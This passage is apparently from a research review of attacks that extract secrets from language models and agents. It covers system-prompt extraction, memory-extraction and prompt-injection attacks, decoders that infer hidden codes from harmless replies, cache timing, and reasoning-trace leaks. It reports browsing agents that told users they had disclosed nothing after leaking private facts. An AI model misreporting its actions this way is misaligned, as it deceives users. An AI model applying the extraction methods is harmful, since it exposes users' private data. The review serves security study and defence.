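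Zheng and colleagues attacked 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many providers, and report success on all of them. The attacks took an average of 4.8 turns on models whose weights the provider keeps private and 1.3 on community-modified versions of open models. A single request to describe their own instructions was enough for 33 of the 41 models.

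The true prompt is unknown for most of these models, so Zheng and colleagues judged success by whether extractions agreed. They converted each extraction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compared extractions from repeated uses of one tactic, as well as extractions from different tactics, and counted the prompt as recovered if the average similarity was at least 0.7. They acknowledge that this does not measure accuracy.

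Only one model, xAI's Grok, returned the text of a prompt. Another 29 percent of the models gave detailed rules, and the remaining 68 percent gave little more than their identity and general guidelines, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Training alone could produce that last kind of answer. A model called directly through an API may have no system prompt unless the customer supplies one, and it would still describe itself in much the same way every time.

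Zheng and colleagues also found that 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six of these never named the right one, no matter how the agent asked. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained output from other companies' models. The errors also show a flaw in the test. A model consistently repeats a falsehood it learned in training, so the test counts the falsehood as a successful extraction.

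They had better evidence for two products. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI has published. The prompt extracted from one of the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had recovered by reverse-engineering the software. Both matches are close, but neither prompt was a well-guarded secret, because the first was public and anyone with Claude Code installed and some skill could read the second.

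Zheng and colleagues also tested four models with prompts they had written themselves, and agreement between attempts tracked accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.94). Every test had a prompt to find, so the correlation can't show what happens when there is none. The average similarity between extraction and original was 0.719 without any protection, 0.676 when the prompt told the model not to reveal it, and 0.587 with a longer warning that described the known tactics. These scores measure how similar the embeddings are, not how much of the prompt was recovered, so two prompts for the same kind of assistant can score high even if they share none of the details an operator wants to hide.

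The agent's ability to adapt helped less than the headline result suggests. With three attempts per model, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests called Raccoon beat the agent on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 to 0.752) and Gemini Flash (0.941 to 0.812). The two were level on Claude Sonnet 4, and the agent was slightly ahead on GPT-4o (0.727 to 0.701). On Claude Sonnet 4, a version of the agent that made plain requests, with no menu of tactics, scored 0.801 and beat the full agent at three attempts. More plain requests didn't improve that score, but the full agent reached 0.867 after five attempts and 0.889 after ten. Adapting helps an attacker mainly when the model resists and the attacker can make more than a few attempts.

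### Why several small questions can succeed

A model or filter that would stop a request for the whole secret may let through a request for a small part of it. Each reply has to pass only its own check, while the attacker adds up everything he has learned. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, express this with the rule for adding up mutual information. If *S* is the secret and *O*₁ to *O*_T are the replies, then

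*I*(*S*; *O*₁, …, *O*_T) = *I*(*S*; *O*₁) + *I*(*S*; *O*₂ | *O*₁) + … + *I*(*S*; *O*_T | *O*₁, …, *O*_T₋₁)

Each term is the information one reply adds to earlier replies, and every term can be small even when together the replies reveal the entire secret.

Their example is a confidential project code of nine random digits, which holds about 30 bits. The assistant refuses to state it, so the attacker asks questions that each rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, such as whether the first digit is five or higher. Thirty correct answers would be enough if each question split the whole range evenly. If the attacker works digit by digit, he needs three or four answers for each digit, about 31 in total on average and 36 at most.

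A refusal can also confirm an attacker's guess if the assistant says when guesses are wrong but declines to comment when they are right. To prevent this, the assistant would have to refuse in the same way whether or not the guess was right, including when a sincere colleague might ask the same question.

However, if the model answers one yes-or-no question wrong, the attacker discards the half of the range that contains the code, and every later question is wasted unless he goes back to check. Balashov and colleagues also describe asking the model to fill in a missing word from a confidential report. A fluent model will offer a word that fits whether or not it has read the report, so the attacker cannot tell from the answer alone whether the word is genuine. The same problem arises with a system prompt that the model may have invented.

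The results that Balashov and colleagues claim for such attacks deserve little weight. They say that an attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90 percent accuracy over 20 turns, and that another attack recovered a key of *n* bits with about *n* yes-or-no questions, more than 99 percent of the time. But their paper does not name the model they attacked, its graph of leakage over successive questions is labelled "illustrative", and the evaluation section promised in its introduction is missing. The paper also does not provide enough for another group to repeat the experiments.

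Two experiments give better evidence for parts of the argument. Zheng and colleagues found that a single request for self-description failed on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, while a two-turn conversation succeeded. Another run took 11 turns. But in these conversations, the attacker gradually got the model used to cooperating until it described its instructions openly. Glukhov and colleagues' decomposition attacks combined individually harmless answers, but the hidden answers were textbook science. Neither experiment shows an attacker assembling a private document from replies that each pass a competent check.

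### Secrets in an agent's memory

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an attacker can instead target short, valuable items in them, such as account numbers and passwords. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack in which the attacker asks an agent to retrieve its past records and include them in its reply. The agent in these experiments kept all users' records in one memory, so one user could ask for another's. The paper acknowledges that separate memories for each user and session would limit the attack.

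Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *SPORE* that up to 87 percent of MEXTRA's attack prompts made an agent built on GPT-4o output every record it had retrieved for that prompt. This figure is a share of prompts, not of all stored records. Cui and colleagues designed Spore, their own attack, for newer models that refuse such open requests.

The goal in Spore is to narrow the secret to at most 20 candidates, since a login page or a bank's telephone line may lock someone out after too many wrong attempts. The attacker asks the model for a slightly altered copy of the secret, under a pretext that makes the data seem unimportant. Because he knows what kind of alteration he asked for, he can list the originals that would produce the reply and try them one by one.

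The pretext and the alteration make the message look harmless. A safety model rated the privacy risk of the attack messages at an average of 11 percent for Spore and 94 percent for MEXTRA.

Cui and colleagues tested two levels of access. With black-box access, the attacker has to try the candidates. With what they call gray-box access, the attacker also sees the ten most probable tokens at each position, which some providers offer to developers. The original characters can appear among these tokens, and the attacker can then work out a single answer without trying a list of candidates.

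The experiments used 560 items of made-up private data, including Social Security numbers, bank accounts, phone passwords and addresses. The table gives the black-box results. It also includes an in-context attack, which fills the prompt with 20 examples of an assistant giving out private data.

| Model | Spore, one attack | Spore, best of five | MEXTRA, one attack | In-context attack, one attack |
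|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 80.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 93.9% | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% | 89.6% | 1.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 22.0% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 35.0% | 62.9% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

On GPT-5.4 mini, a single in-context attack did slightly better than Spore, although Cui and colleagues say that Spore beats the other methods throughout. Elsewhere, Spore did much better than the other methods. MEXTRA never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer who tested only with open requests would have thought the model safe.

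If the attacker is limited to 20 guesses, the figures for one attack apply. The higher figures combine five attacks, each of which can produce its own list of up to 20 guesses, so together they could require as many as 100. A successful attacker needed 5.45 guesses on average. Cui and colleagues call these guesses "queries", but the attacker makes them after the model has replied.

Repeating the attack also helped less than independent attempts would. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded independently with 70 percent probability, all five attempts would fail for only about 0.2 percent of items. In the experiment, all five failed for 20 percent. The attack evidently fails on some secrets however often the attacker repeats it, and simple query bounds don't account for this kind of dependence between replies.

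Gray-box access did not clearly improve results. It raised the success rate of a single attack on GPT-5.4 from 69.5 to 73.4 percent but lowered it on GPT-5.4 mini from 60.5 to 44.8 percent. However, the gray-box attacker gives one answer rather than a list of 20, so its successes identify the secret more precisely.

Cui and colleagues estimate that Spore leaks between 1 and 1.5 bits per query on GPT-5.4. They use Kaneko and Baldwin's simpler formula and measure how fast the attacker's chance of failure falls with repeated attacks. This estimate greatly understates how much a successful reply reveals. A random nine-digit number holds 29.9 bits, and a reply that narrows it to 20 equally likely candidates leaves 4.3 bits of uncertainty, so the reply reveals more than 25 bits.

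In these tests, the private data was already in the model's context and the attacker could query the model directly through its API. The results show what an attacker can get with that access, but not how often a stranger can gain such access to someone else's personal assistant.

### How a question selects documents

Most company assistants and many memory systems hold far more text than fits in the context, so the software chooses what the model will read. In a common arrangement, it turns the question into an embedding **q**, compares it with the stored embedding **d** of each passage, and ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two:

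similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

Only the few passages with the highest scores enter the context. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that other systems match keywords, follow links in a graph or combine several methods. In each case, the wording of the question helps determine which private text the model receives.

An attacker's message must therefore bring the right passages into the context and get the model to put them in its reply. MEXTRA's prompts have a separate part for each task. The "locator" specifies the records the attacker wants, and the "aligner" asks for them in a form that the agent will output. A direct request to repeat everything in the context can reveal only the passages that the search has just fetched, so the attacker has to change the subject and ask again to get the rest.

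This slows the attacker down. If a store holds 1,000 passages and each question returns five, he needs at least 200 questions to see them all. If the search picked passages at random, 200 questions would cover only about 63 percent of them, because later questions would return passages he had already seen.

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) measured this kind of coverage on agent memory with an unrelated attack also named SPORE. The attacker controls a tool that the agent uses, so this is not a query attack. Text in the tool's responses steers the agent's memory searches towards records it has not yet fetched. The attack recovered 47 percent of the records with 20 triggers and 80 percent with unlimited triggers. An attacker who can only ask questions must also cover the store, but has to do so through the chat.

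An attacker can also ask ordinary questions about what the documents say instead of asking the model to repeat them. The assistant is meant to answer such questions, so refusal training is unlikely to make it decline. Because the reply paraphrases the source, a filter for long copied passages will miss it.

Permissions can stop both approaches. If the search runs with the user's permissions, documents the user may not open never reach the context, so no wording can extract them. Balashov and colleagues describe this as the ideal behaviour of such systems, but for their attacks they assume that the model can draw on documents the attacker has no right to see. That can happen when a company sets permissions too loosely, or when it has trained the model on the documents, because restrictions on the search don't apply to what the weights contain.

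### One patient's chat in a summary of many

Some systems deliberately combine the private text of many people. Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its chatbot without reading individual conversations. One model writes a short description of each chat, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 chats. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a third checks the summary for personal information.

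In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of this system that they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a user's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the user has discussed. He holds his own conversations mentioning the same details, so that the software groups them with the user's chat. His chats also contain instructions for the models that describe and summarise the group, so the attack is also a prompt injection.

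The attacker plants one chat fewer than the minimum group size. If the user's chat is grouped with his, the group reaches the minimum and a summary appears; otherwise, the software discards the group. A minimum size protects people only when the attacker doesn't control the rest of the group, and here he wrote all but one of the chats. The database trackers exploited a similar weakness.

CLIOPATRA also requires the attacker to see the summaries. The chatbot's replies to his own conversations contain no information about the user, so he learns nothing if Anthropic keeps the summaries private. In the other query attacks, by contrast, the attacker always receives the output.

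Annamalai and colleagues mixed synthetic medical chats, which were the targets, with real conversations from a public collection. Their attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the targets, and the answers he was confident of were almost always right. With 100,000 chats in the system, his answers remained as reliable, but he recovered fewer histories. The researchers also gave him a list of diseases the user might have, which makes the answer easier to recognise.

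When Annamalai and colleagues reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it, commented on the attack's feasibility, and described safeguards it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access. In August 2026 it began a pilot that gives outside researchers access to the system, and published summaries from the pilot. It also reported that outside testers had been unable to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider someone who can both plant chats and read the summaries, a combination the pilot makes more likely. They think Clio's protection now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, potentially millions, into the live service.

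## Experiments that infer a secret from harmless replies

A reply can reveal a secret without containing it in any form, so even a filter that recognised every disguised copy of the secret would let that reply through. Fairoze and colleagues have tested this most fully, using the guessing game described earlier, in which the attacker tries to guess a property of the hidden context from the replies.

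### Learning how replies vary with the secret

The attacker first practises on his own account, as described earlier. For a yes-or-no property, he records replies to harmless prompts in many contexts where the property holds and many where it doesn't. This gives him an estimate of *P*(*r* | *p*, *b*), the probability that the model answers prompt *p* with reply *r* when the property has the value *b* (1 for yes, 0 for no). He then sends *k* prompts to the victim's assistant and chooses the value of *b* that makes the replies he received most probable. That is, he picks the *b* with the larger product

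*P*(*r*₁ | *p*₁, *b*) × *P*(*r*₂ | *p*₂, *b*) × … × *P*(*r*ₖ | *p*ₖ, *b*)

Suppose an assistant, asked to suggest a restaurant, mentions alcohol-free drinks in 60 percent of replies when its owner is pregnant and in 40 percent when she isn't. One mention proves little. But if seven replies out of ten mention them, the odds of pregnancy rise by a factor of 1.5⁷ × (2/3)³, or about five. An attacker who began with even odds would then be about 83 percent sure that the owner is pregnant.

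Real replies vary in too many ways to count like this, so Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models as decoders. A decoder takes a reply and outputs a probability for each possible value of the secret. The researchers call this attack passive because the attacker makes ordinary requests and the target model answers them normally. In an active attack, the attacker words his messages so that the target model puts the secret into its output.

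### Codes of one to eight digits

Fairoze and colleagues tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They put a random code in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it or hint at it. None of the models revealed a code when asked directly. For each model and code length, the researchers drew 1,000 codes and collected ten replies per code to each harmless prompt. They used 18 kinds of prompt and held back a tenth of the codes to test the decoders.

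| Length of code | Best results | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% on six models, 99% on Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% on GPT-5.4 nano | 10% |
| 2 digits | Whole code: 100% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole code: 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | Single digits: 41% correct on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano never did better than chance at four or more digits. The eight-digit result would not give an attacker a usable number. If every digit had the same 41 percent chance of being right, the whole number would be right less than once in a thousand attempts. Much of the leakage is in the first digit, which the best decoder for Gemini 3.1 Pro always recovered.

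Only 100 two-digit codes exist, and every code in that test had also appeared in training, so the decoder didn't have to generalize to unfamiliar codes. This is realistic for two-digit codes, since an attacker can go through all 100 in advance, but he couldn't do the same for a longer secret.

The 82 percent result doesn't have this weakness. It comes from a larger experiment with 50,000 draws, in which the researchers tested only codes they had left out of training. The attacker also guessed each code one digit at a time, using each guess in the next request. With fixed prompts, the attacker recovered 44 percent of the codes from Opus 4.6. But on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the digit-by-digit method recovered only 23 percent of the codes, compared with 44 percent for fixed prompts.

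Preparing the digit-by-digit attack on Opus 4.6 took 200,000 queries, which would cost about $5,000 at August 2026 prices. A two-digit decoder takes about 4,000 queries and costs about $54. The attacker pays this once per model and can then use the decoder on any number of victims.

### How an avoided number gives itself away

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to what they call suppression. A model that has to protect a number tends to avoid writing it, even where it would appear only by harmless coincidence.

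Suppose the secret is 47, and the model avoids it when the attacker asks for random numbers between 00 and 99. Every other number should make up about one percent of the list. In a list of 200, each of them has a 13 percent chance of not appearing, so about 13 numbers besides 47 will be missing by luck, and the attacker can't tell which one the model avoided. In a list of 1,000, the chance that even one other number is missing by luck is below half a percent, so if only 47 is missing, it is almost certainly the secret.

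Models are poor at choosing numbers at random. They pick some often and others hardly ever. A number's absence from the replies is therefore much more revealing if the model normally picks that number often, so the attacker first has to learn how often the model picks each one.

Fairoze and colleagues define suppression as

1 − *P*(secret) / *P*(uniform)

where *P*(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length the model writes, and *P*(uniform) is how often it would appear if the model chose evenly. The result is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it as often as chance would predict. Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 for two-digit codes, which means that the secret made up about 0.37 percent of its numbers instead of 1 percent.

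Several results support this explanation. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context, the decoder recovered only the protected number and did no better than chance on the others. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (p = 0.0011). But this correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among three leaky models analysed separately, it fell to 0.5, though three models are too few for that figure to be meaningful. Within this group, Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 although it suppressed less.

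Fairoze and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying the wording of the confidentiality instruction. For each model, they trained a decoder on replies given under their standard instruction, then applied it unchanged to replies given under four other wordings. The table shows the share of digits the decoder got right for two-digit codes, where guessing would get 10 percent.

| How the context protects the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
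|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 64.3% | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Strict rule, with the code placed at the end | 46.7% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Standard instruction | 43.3% | 42.0% | 70.3% |
| One short sentence | 5.4% | 17.0% | 69.5% |
| Line in a memory file, with a general note on confidentiality | 4.5% | 8.3% | 65.6% |

On Opus 4.6, the most forceful instruction made the secret far easier to recover. The low figures at the bottom of the table could be partly because a decoder trained on one wording misreads replies produced under another. But that can't explain why the formal policy leaked more than the wording the decoder was trained on. The casual wordings also caused almost no suppression when this was measured without a decoder. The test covered only ten secrets that the decoder hadn't seen, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

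In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, a longer warning reduced how much of a system prompt an attacker could extract openly. But on some models, the same kind of warning may increase how much an attacker can infer, which would leave operators with a trade-off.

Suppression can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They removed every digit from the replies before decoding them, so a decoder could hardly rely on which numbers the model avoided. A decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified the secret in 61 percent of 80 test cases on Opus 4.6, against 10 percent by guessing. On GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only response length reached 41 percent. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the training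 labels, so the signal was real.

The researchers also followed one open model, OLMo 3 32B Think, through its training. A two-digit code holds 6.64 bits, and the decoder's remaining uncertainty about the code fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 bits at the end. The researchers take this drop as evidence that training a model to follow instructions better increases leakage. The training did add to the leak, but the decoder could already recover more than half of the 6.64 bits from the model before this training began.

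Fairoze and colleagues also make the broader claim that more capable models leak more, but the evidence for it is weaker. Models that rank higher in a public comparison write less varied numbers, but this relationship is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is left out, and they call it only suggestive.

### Where the digit attack weakens

The headline figures are best cases, because the researchers reported whichever prompt, decoder and number of queries worked best for each model and code length. Most of the leakage came from requests for lists of numbers with as many digits as the code. Stories, recipes and ordinary conversation revealed almost nothing about two-digit codes. Replies to real requests did leak information about the secret, but in that test the secret was a single digit. An email assistant that refused to generate long lists of random numbers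 would deny the attacker the best source of leaked information.

The decoder also works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the context singles out the secret. According to Fairoze and colleagues, a general instruction to be discreet doesn't give the model a particular value to avoid, so the decoder has nothing to detect.

A realistic context can weaken the attack further. In an easier condition, the context announced the secret and held only three other numbers. In a more realistic one, the secret was an item in a memory file and a short biography contained six other numbers. The decoder's success on two-digit codes was lower in the realistic condition for two models, falling from 38 to 3 percent on Opus 4.6 and from 49 to 1 percent, the rate expected from guessing, on GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unaffected, at 54 and 60 percent. Even in the easier condition, the decoder recovered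 only 1.4 percent of four-digit codes from Opus 4.6, which is 140 times the rate expected from guessing but far below 82 percent.

All these secrets were random digits. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover free text, such as a sentence from a contract, because their method chooses from a finite list of possible values. A date of birth, or a PIN that someone chose for its meaning, could be easier or harder to recover than random digits.

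The attacker normally trains his decoder on the victim's own model, but decoders also partly worked on other models that leaked in similar ways. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* takes this transfer between models further. Its attacker sends harmless queries to a strong model and uses a weaker one as a stand-in to work out what the replies imply. Its success rate reached 80 percent against models that process images as well as text, and rose with the number of queries. With additional "grey-box" access, it reached 100 percent on both text-only and image models. These are again maximum figures, so they show that such attacks can work, but not how often.

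Fairoze and colleagues collected their main results in April 2026, and xAI withdrew both Grok models the following month. Nobody appears to have published results of the digit test on later models, so it is unclear whether newer training has changed the leak.

### Memories that leave a trace

Besides codes, personal assistants hold other information, much of it in ordinary language. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2026) provides made-up user profiles for testing whether a model shares stored memories only when the task calls for them. In its tests, telling models to be careful about privacy made them share everything or nothing instead of judging each case.

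Fairoze and colleagues used one of these profiles to test whether a reply reveals that a particular memory was in the context. They gave Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 memories and had it write routine texts. They then used a decoder to predict from each text whether a given memory had been present. They compared the decoder with a language model that searched the text for memories repeated openly.

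The main measure, the advantage, is the share of present memories that the attacker detects minus the share of absent memories that the attacker reports as present. The decoder scored 0.319 and the text-reading judge 0.058. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote an email explaining changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which both methods detected. Only the decoder detected that the context also included a memory of reading two books on adoption, which the email did not mention.

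Even with an advantage of 0.319, the decoder was far from reliable. It detected 64 percent of the memories that were present but also reported 32 percent of those that were absent. If half of all users had a certain memory, a positive result would be right about two times in three. If one user in twenty had it, a positive result would be right only about one time in ten. When the researchers adjusted the decoder to raise as few false alarms as the judge, it detected 14 percent of the memories, compared with 8 percent for the judge.

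The attacker also has to know which memory to look for, and the experiment covered only one profile. The judge was also fairly weak, because it searched for repetition without drawing conclusions from the text.

### A full Social Security number

Nine random digits are too many for the passive decoder, so Fairoze and colleagues tried an active prompt-injection attack on a personal assistant whose files contained a made-up Social Security number. They ran 70 trials on each of two models. Neither model disclosed the number when asked directly.

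The attack recovered the first digit in 97.1 percent of trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 88.6 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it succeeded, it then recovered the other eight digits in 76.5 percent of trials on Opus 4.6 and 46.8 percent on Gemini. It therefore recovered the whole number in about 74 percent of all trials on Opus 4.6 and 41 percent on Gemini. A longer context made the attack less successful on Opus 4.6 but slightly more successful on Gemini, so operators can't rely on a long context to hide a secret.

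Opus 4.6 also wrote the number out in plain text in 69 of its 70 trials, while Gemini never did. A filter that withheld any reply containing a Social Security number would have stopped those leaks but blocked none of Gemini's replies.

### What an honest recipient can guess

Some replies contain clues that anyone could interpret without a decoder. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. The recipient in their experiments means no harm and asks for nothing private. If an assistant asks a travel coordinator for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the coordinator may well conclude that the traveller has diabetes.

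This risk grows as language models get better at drawing such conclusions themselves. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can infer personal attributes from small cues in people's online writing. Huang and colleagues then applied the same ability to text that an assistant writes for its user.

The experiments combined ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten tasks, leaving out implausible combinations. The attributes included diabetes, pregnancy, religion and low income. Each attribute appeared in the assistant's memory as three records, such as a tax-form entry listing medical supplies. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the assistant's message and made at most three guesses about its sender.

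Huang and colleagues counted leaks only where the task did not require the sensitive records. They also had the assistant write messages without those records in memory, and subtracted how often the guesser still named the attribute. The table shows how often a message named the attribute and how often the guesser inferred it, with and without an instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Named, no instruction | Inferred, no instruction | Named, with instruction | Inferred, with instruction |
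|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never named the attribute, but the guesser could still infer it in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases. More reasoning didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol, whose inferred rate with the instruction was 29.4 percent at low effort and 28.6 percent at high effort. Removing the condition's name from the memory records made no difference either, because the remaining details, such as insulin, were enough to infer it.

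The scoring makes leaks look more common and more subtle than they are. Huang and colleagues generated five messages for each case and counted a leak if any of them gave the attribute away. The rate for a single message must be lower, perhaps as low as 5 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol if each leaky case leaked only once. The researchers also counted an attribute as named only if the message contained a word from a fixed list. The list for Judaism includes "Jewish" but not "kosher" or "Shabbat", so a message saying that the user observes Shabbat counts as an inference. A good filter for sensitive topics could catch that message, though it would miss a request for a quiet room.

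This test uses newer models than the digit experiments and measures a different leak. Recent models still include unnecessary clues in their messages, but the test doesn't show whether a trained decoder could recover a number from them.

### What a browsing agent's clicks reveal

An assistant that browses the web can also reveal private information through its choices. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents learn a private fact about the user on one website and then complete a task on another. In one case, the agent reads in a membership list that the user is an officer of a trade union. It then registers him for a community event, either through that union, through another organisation or without naming any. The user has told the agent not to give any website his personal details, but if it chooses the union, the event's website records that choice.

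The second website only has to offer several options and keep an ordinary log, so it needs no malicious instructions. This leak falls just outside this report's definition of a query attack, because a click is an outgoing request rather than a reply. But a list of permitted destinations doesn't stop this leak either, since the user sent the agent to that website on purpose.

The experiment covered 20 kinds of private fact and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agents that had learned a fact chose the option matching it in 61.1 percent of 7,630 sessions. Shahriar and colleagues changed the fact from session to session and shuffled the options to rule out a preference for certain options. Agents chose the same options 1.2 percent of the time when a different fact was true. Agents that had learned nothing chose the neutral option in 87.2 percent of sessions,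 while agents that had learned a fact chose it in 31.2 percent.

The leak depended heavily on the kind of fact. Shahriar and colleagues scored each kind by how much more often agents chose the matching option when they knew the fact than when they didn't. Occupation, subscription plan and similar attributes scored between 73 and 96 percentage points, while the user's bank or health provider scored under 3. For the bank and health provider, agents usually took a neutral route, such as typing in details by hand, so they can apply the instruction when they recognise that a choice would disclose something.

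In 18.1 percent of sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but in more than half of those sessions it then chose the matching option anyway. After about a third of all leaks, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal information, so a user who relied on the agent's account would miss many of these leaks.

Agents leaked much more when the earlier task had required the private fact (average score 70.7) than when they had merely come across it (32.0). They usually copied a fact into their notes if they had needed it, and facts in the notes leaked at about the same high rate whether or not the earlier task had required them. An agent that kept fewer notes between websites might therefore leak less.

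Some of these choices may have been what the user wanted. A doctor who asks for relevant resources is arguably better served by a collection for clinicians than by a general one, even though both complete the task. The researchers also used simple websites they had built, and the software kept the agent's full history in its context, so the 61.1 percent figure may not carry over to ordinary browsing.

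### Secrets revealed by response times

A customer can also learn something about other customers' prompts by measuring how long a model takes to start answering. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token, and many providers cache the results. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the software reuses the cached results and the reply starts sooner.

If customers share a prompt cache, an attacker can send a guess at how another customer's prompt begins and time the response. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Because the cache matches text from the start, the attacker can extend the guess piece by piece. Suppose a known form letter ends in a four-digit code, each digit is a separate token and the cache matches one token at a time. The attacker then needs at most ten guesses for each digit, or 40 in total, instead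 of up to 10,000. In practice the attack takes more guesses, because network delays and server load also affect response times.

This attack exploits the software around the model, so refusals by the model don't prevent it. It also works on a secret in another customer's context, whereas the other attacks in this section need access to an assistant that holds the secret.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. They sent long prompts of random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another and checked whether replies to the second set started sooner than replies to new prompts. Seven providers shared a cache among all their customers. At OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, this sharing affected a model that turns text into embeddings, while the OpenAI chat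 model in the audit shared its cache only within each customer's organisation. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

The audit proved that the channel existed but did not recover anyone's private prompt. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), three laboratory attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, did reconstruct victims' prompts, with a 100 percent success rate. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cautions that the strength of the signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the system is, whereas earlier work had treated these leaks as equally exploitable everywhere. A success rate measured on one test server is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a busy commercial service.

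The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache, but Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that this made the typical wait for the first token about 45 percent longer on a mid-sized model under moderate load. Their alternative keeps the shared cache and counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, the software delays its replies so that a match takes as long as a miss. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of three published attacks to roughly that of guessing.

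Yan and Zhang's defence relies on a long secret taking many guesses, which they prove with the same inequality that Kaneko and Baldwin used for queries. They do not claim that the guesses made before the limit reveal nothing. An attacker who only wants to know which of two diagnoses follows a standard opening may need just one or two guesses.

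## Experiments on private data in reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. If someone asks a restaurant-booking assistant for its user's age, the model often restates the question together with the age before considering whether to share it. Even if it decides to refuse, the age is in the trace.

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* that developers don't usually train reasoning models to follow instructions in their traces. In their tests, Qwen 3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, followed 90 percent of checkable instructions in its answers but only 38 percent in its traces. A model may therefore follow a confidentiality rule in its answer but ignore it in its trace.

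An outsider can learn what the trace contains in three ways. The provider or operator may display it. The model may keep reasoning after it has begun its answer, so that the reasoning appears in the reply. Or the attacker may prompt the model to repeat its reasoning. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that an attacker who can see the trace needs fewer queries.

### How often private data appears

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models with 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Eight were reasoning models, and the other five were ordinary ones from the same families. The main test was a reconstruction of AirGapAgent, an unreleased benchmark. It has 20 invented user profiles of 26 facts each, from phone numbers to religious beliefs, and eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. In each of the 4,160 test items, someone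 asks the assistant for one fact, and a label indicates whether sharing it suits the scenario.

The reasoning models had instructions to write placeholders instead of private values in their traces, but they rarely did. Placeholders appeared in 5.4 percent of DeepSeek-R1's traces and in about 1 percent or fewer of the others'. Private data appeared in 19 percent of traces from s1-32B, 78 percent from its successor s1.1-32B, and roughly half from the remaining six models.

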